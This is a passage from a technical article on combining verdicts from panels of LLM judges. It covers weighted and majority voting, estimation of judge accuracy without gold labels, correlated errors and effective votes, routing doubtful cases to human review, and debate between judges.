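where K is the number of possible answers. With two possible answers, accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 give weights of 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41. The first judge therefore outvotes the other two, and when it disagrees with both of them it is still right 80% of the time. A simple majority vote would be right on 79% of all items, compared with 90% for the first judge alone.

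Under the formula, majority voting is the best rule when all the judges are equally accurate. In the example, the two weaker judges could outvote the first only if the first judge's accuracy fell below 69%. Using the accuracies themselves as weights would be a mistake, because the two weaker judges would then outvote the first by 1.2 to 0.9.

Estimating the judges' weights requires gold labels. If a judge is right on 45 of 50 labelled items, its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 79% to 96%, and its weight anywhere from 1.3 to 3.1.

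### Estimating errors without gold labels

If judges' errors are independent, the rates at which they agree reveal how accurate they are. Suppose good and bad answers are equally common and each judge is equally accurate on both. If P₁₂ is the share of items on which judges 1 and 2 agree, and a₁ and a₂ are their accuracies, then

2P₁₂ − 1 = (2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1).

Three judges give three such equations, which are enough to find all three accuracies if the judges do better than chance. In the example, the first judge agrees with each of the others on 58% of items, and those two agree with each other on 52%. Solving the equations gives accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 without any gold labels.

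Dawid and Skene published a more general method in 1979. It estimates each judge's rate of every kind of error, usually in four steps:

1. Use the majority verdicts as provisional labels.
2. Estimate each judge's error rates against those labels.
3. Use the error rates to recalculate the probability of each possible label for every item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

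Because the method treats passing a bad answer and failing a good one as separate errors, it can account for how strict each judge is. Suppose a strict judge passes 60% of good answers and 5% of bad ones, while a lenient judge passes 95% and 50%. A pass from the strict judge multiplies the odds that an answer is good by 12, while a pass from the lenient judge multiplies them by only 1.9. A fail from the lenient judge divides the odds by 10, which is strong evidence that the answer is bad.

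When judges share errors, the method can badly misestimate their accuracy. Suppose the two weaker judges in the example make many of the same mistakes and agree on 80% of items, though each is still right only 60% of the time. The three equations then give an accuracy of about 60% for the first judge and about 89% for the other two. An operator who trusted these estimates would give the most weight to the two worst judges.

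### Nine judges, two effective votes

Shared errors are common in practice. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, label 1,000 items from each of three parts of ChaosNLI. In two parts, MNLI and SNLI, the judge decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, AlphaNLI, it chooses the more plausible of two explanations. The gold label is the majority choice of 100 people. Kohli also tested the judges on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better.

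For each pair of judges, Kohli calculated the correlation between their errors. If k judges' errors have the same variance σ² and an average correlation of φ, the variance of their average is σ²[1 + (k − 1)φ]/k. Independent judges numbering n_eff would have a variance of σ²/n_eff. Setting the two equal gives the number of effective votes:

n_eff = k/[1 + (k − 1)φ].

On MNLI the average correlation was 0.391, so nine judges had 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. Panels of five already averaged 1.96 effective votes.

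The last column of the table comes from a simulation in which the judges kept their own error rates but voted independently.

| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best judge | Panel if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

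Some of the correlation between judges' errors comes from the items, because everyone makes more errors on hard ones. Kohli drew ten human labels independently for each ChaosNLI item and found that they amounted to only 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes. A fair target for nine judges on these datasets is therefore about four to six effective votes, but the judges still fell well short of that.

Changing the prompt's wording, the order of the labels or the temperature had almost no effect on the MNLI result. Asking the judges to reason before answering reduced the number of effective votes to 1.94. Using one judge from each family did not help either. The average error correlation was about 0.44 for two judges from the same family and 0.39 for two from different families. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude and Gemini, which are from different families. Mixing families can still limit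 how much family preference affects a ranking.

Newer models share even more of their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 RewardBench pairs. Each model was right on 91% to 93% of pairs, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so their three votes were equivalent to only 1.41 independent votes.

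A panel with a higher number of effective votes is not always more accurate. Hossain and colleagues found that adding five weaker open models to six frontier ones raised the number of effective votes from 1.88 to 3.83 but accuracy only from 90.0% to 91.5%. That gain could come from having an odd number of judges, because six judges could tie and the researchers counted ties as errors. A panel of just GPT, Claude and Grok reached 93.3%.

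Correlated votes also make comparisons between systems look too certain. Ten judges who each compare 100 pairs of answers produce 1,000 votes, but not 1,000 independent observations. Hossain and colleagues compared a test that treated every vote as independent with one that treated each pair of answers as a single observation. On instruction sets drawn from one RewardBench category, the first test found a significant difference 79% of the time and the second 52%. The better answers were known in advance, so the extra findings were not false alarms, but the first test would produce too many false alarms if the two systems were equally good. On mathematics, the two tests almost always agreed.

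### Allowing for dependence

A better voting rule would count shared evidence only once. Suppose judge A is right 75% of the time, and judges B and C are each right 70% of the time. If B and C disagree with A and all three make independent errors, B and C are probably right (64%). If C is a copy of B, its vote adds no information and A is probably right (56%), so treating C as independent would favor the less likely answer.

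Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, adapt a model from physics to this problem. Let J_j be 1 if judge j passes an answer and 0 if it fails it. For answers whose true label is y, the probability of a set of votes is proportional to

exp(Σ_j h_j·J_j + Σ_{j<k} W_jk·J_j·J_k).

Here h_j is judge j's tendency to pass answers, and W_jk is positive if judges j and k tend to pass the same ones. Both can depend on y. If the W values are the same for good and bad answers, the best rule is still a weighted vote, with weights that account for the dependence between judges. If they differ, the best rule also depends on which judges voted together.

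Agreement among judges can be informative even when single votes are not. Suppose every judge passes half of the good answers and half of the bad ones, but the judges all vote alike on good answers and independently on bad ones. A single judge would be useless, but with many judges, a unanimous vote to pass or fail would identify a good answer almost perfectly. Although real judges are unlikely to behave this way, the example shows that a method based only on individual accuracy can miss information in the votes.

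Balasubramanian and colleagues report that their method did better than the classical ones on relevance, toxicity and summarisation tasks with six judges. However, their model is more complicated. For nine judges it has 36 values of W for each label, as well as nine values of h, and estimating them all reliably takes many items.

The best rule also depends on which judges share errors. Hossain and colleagues found that one filter worked better when most judges failed together and another when a small group did. They then used 100 labelled examples per dataset to choose between these filters and majority voting. They chose majority voting for each of eight outside datasets about factual accuracy, so it is a sensible default until labelled examples show that another rule is better.

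### The panel or its best judge?

Kohli tested whether better rules for combining verdicts could close the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and the accuracy predicted if the judges' errors were independent. Dawid and Skene's method raised accuracy on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 89.5%, closing about 11% of the gap, the best result from any stable method. On MNLI, the same method lowered accuracy from 72.0% to 70.7%. Weighting judges by accuracy gained at most 0.2 points on any dataset. A third rule, based on the correlations between judges, closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than majority voting on AlphaNLI.

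The results do not fully support Kohli's conclusion that the problem is the correlated judges rather than the voting rule. Giving all the weight to the best judge is also a voting rule, and it would have closed 46% of the gap on SNLI, 33% on AlphaNLI and 41% on RewardBench. The votes therefore contained more information than the tested rules used. Kohli's description also suggests that the accuracy weights were the accuracies themselves, which differ much less between judges than the log-odds weights do.

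An operator cannot identify the best judge without gold labels, and the best judge may change with the task. Qwen3-32B was the most accurate judge on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was third, but Claude was the most accurate on SNLI. Distinguishing between judges with similar accuracy also takes many labels. If two judges differ by three points in accuracy and exactly one of them is right on 15% of items, the operator needs about 640 labelled items to estimate the difference with a 95% margin of error of three points.

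Earlier work was more favourable to panels. Verga and colleagues (2024) proposed PoLL, a panel of smaller models from different families, and reported that it did better than a single large judge across six datasets. Kohli attributes the different results to PoLL being compared with the average judge. A panel can easily be more accurate than its average member but less accurate than its best one. In the example with accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, the average is 70%, the majority vote reaches 79% and the best judge reaches 90%. This may not be the whole explanation, because a single large judge can be more accurate than the average member of a panel.

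A panel of judges is sometimes more accurate than its best member. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judges, each a combination of a model and a prompt, to check product information for online shops. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.36, so their 21 votes were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones, but the panel was still more accurate than any single judge. Errors were more closely correlated within model families (0.53) than between them (0.34), so adding a new family helped more than adding another prompt.

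A panel's majority vote can also be less accurate than its judges are on average. On 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about safe answers, Hossain and colleagues' three frontier judges averaged 71% accuracy, but their majority vote reached 68%. The number of effective votes therefore cannot predict on its own whether a panel will beat its members. The judges' relative accuracy and the pattern of their errors also matter.

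Asking one judge several times is a poor substitute for a panel. Yang and colleagues tested the smallest Qwen3 model on LLMBar and found an accuracy of 46.3% with one verdict, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. The error correlation between repeated verdicts from Qwen3 models was at least 0.94, so five verdicts counted for little more than one effective vote.

Several newer methods do better than majority voting. Ai and colleagues estimate the judges' accuracies from their patterns of agreement and report consistent gains on preference data, multiple-choice questions and a maternal health dataset. Kohli cites another method, CARE, which models influences shared by several judges and reduced error by up to 25%. The 11% figure therefore applies only to the methods Kohli tested. But a method that beats majority voting may not beat the best single judge.

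Choosing panel members carefully may help more than changing the voting rule. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges from a pool of 32 and replaced up to two members. On all four datasets, some replacement made the panel's errors more varied and raised its accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points. The added judges ranked between 15th and 32nd in individual accuracy, and the removed ones ranked in the top six. The improvement came from removing strong judges that made the same mistakes as one another. Finding such replacements requires gold labels.

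### What unanimity shows

A unanimous verdict is more likely to be right than a split one, but it can still be wrong. On MNLI, Kohli's nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items, and their verdict matched the human majority on 90.9% of those. On the other 681 items, the judges' majority verdict was right 63.1% of the time. Unanimous verdicts were wrong about once in eleven cases, but would have been wrong only about once in 5,000 if the judges' errors had been independent.

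Some of those 29 errors may be debatable. Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagreed, so the judges may sometimes have chosen a label that almost half of the people preferred. The 90.9% figure also comes from one dataset, so it is not a general estimate of how reliable unanimous judges are.

An operator can estimate how often unanimous judges are wrong by having people label a random sample of unanimous verdicts. Checking only split verdicts would never reveal an error that all the judges share. If people find no errors in 100 unanimous verdicts, the true error rate could still be about 3%.

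### Sending doubtful verdicts to people

When gold labels are too expensive to collect for every item, people can review only the doubtful ones. According to Kohli, *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2025) uses a single judge's confidence to decide which cases to send to people, with a mathematical guarantee on the result.

An operator can test a confidence threshold on a labelled sample to get a statistical guarantee on how often the judge's verdicts above it will disagree with people. Suppose the target is at most 10%. If 200 labelled cases fall above a threshold chosen in advance, and the judge disagrees with the human labels on no more than 12 of them, the operator can be 95% confident of meeting the target. Trying several thresholds and keeping the best would require a stricter test. The guarantee applies only to cases like those in the sample, so it may not hold for new kinds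 of answers.

Disagreement between judges is another possible signal, but acting on it can require a lot of human review. If people had reviewed every split verdict in Kohli's MNLI test, accuracy would have risen from 72.0% to 97.1%, but they would have had to review 68% of the items. The remaining errors would all have been in unanimous verdicts.

The SCUR risk score from Ba and colleagues can also find some errors in verdicts that a strong majority of judges support. Keeping only the 80% of verdicts with the lowest risk raised accuracy by an average of 4.6 points, and keeping only the lowest-risk half raised it by 12.2 points. The score worked with majority voting and the four other voting rules tested, including Dawid and Skene's method. An operator can therefore change the voting rule without replacing the system that selects cases for review.

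Sending every disagreement to human reviewers is wasteful when the judges disagree because some are stricter than others. In the Office benchmark, at least one judge dissented on roughly a quarter of assertions, and most of those disagreements were about how complete an answer had to be. Settling that question once would leave fewer cases for people to review.

### Letting judges discuss

Judges can also read one another's arguments and vote again. Yang and colleagues paired judges for up to three rounds of rebuttals on LLMBar. Accuracy rose by 24 to 32 points between the first round and the final verdict when a weak judge debated a much stronger one, but by 0.5 to 5 points when the judges were from the same family or both strong.

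The largest gains may be weak evidence that discussion helps. Some could come from how the experiment counted unreadable first-round verdicts, and a weak judge can also improve by deferring to a strong one. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and GLM-5.1 reached 89.7% after their debate, but GLM-5.1 scored 90.0% by itself, so the operator could have skipped the debate and used GLM-5.1 alone.

Discussion also makes the final votes less independent, because each judge has seen the other's reasons. Agreement after a debate is therefore weaker evidence than the same agreement between judges that worked separately. An operator who tries this method should save the first votes and the full text of every round, and compare the final verdicts with both the stronger judge's own verdicts and a simple vote.

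### When to report the disagreement

Some uses require a single verdict. A system that blocks harmful text has to decide whether to show each answer, and the rule for combining the judges' verdicts should depend on how much harm each kind of error does. If showing a bad answer is much more harmful than withholding a good one, one judge's objection may be enough to block an answer. In the Office benchmark, requiring all three judges to pass an assertion would give a pass rate close to Gemini's 42%, while requiring only one would give a rate close to Claude's 64%.

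Benchmark maintainers can publish each judge's scores next to the combined result, so that readers can see whether the judges disagree about the level of the scores or about which system is better. If the ranking changes with the judge and there are no gold labels to show which ranking is correct, the maintainers should report the order as unresolved.

Disagreement among people is worth reporting when it persists after they have understood the question and seen the relevant facts. Disagreement among a panel of model judges is a poor substitute for human disagreement. On MNLI, how much Kohli's judges disagreed about an item correlated at only 0.30 with how much people did.

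Li and colleagues measured how well a panel can reproduce the spread of human labels. Let h be the shares of people who chose each label and p the shares of judges who did. The panel's error on an item is the sum of the squared differences between p and h. For m randomly chosen people, the expected error is (1 − Σh²)/m, so the panel is worth

(1 − Σh²) / Σ(p − h)²

people, with the top and bottom each averaged over all items. If people split 60–30–10 and judges split 90–10–0, the panel is worth 0.54/0.14, or about 3.9 people, on that item.

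By this measure, 32 judges were equivalent to 2.3 people on MNLI, 3.8 on SNLI and 3.4 on AlphaNLI. Li and colleagues estimate that adding any number of similar judges would not raise these figures above 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7. On these tasks, asking five people about each item would show human disagreement more accurately than any number of such judges.
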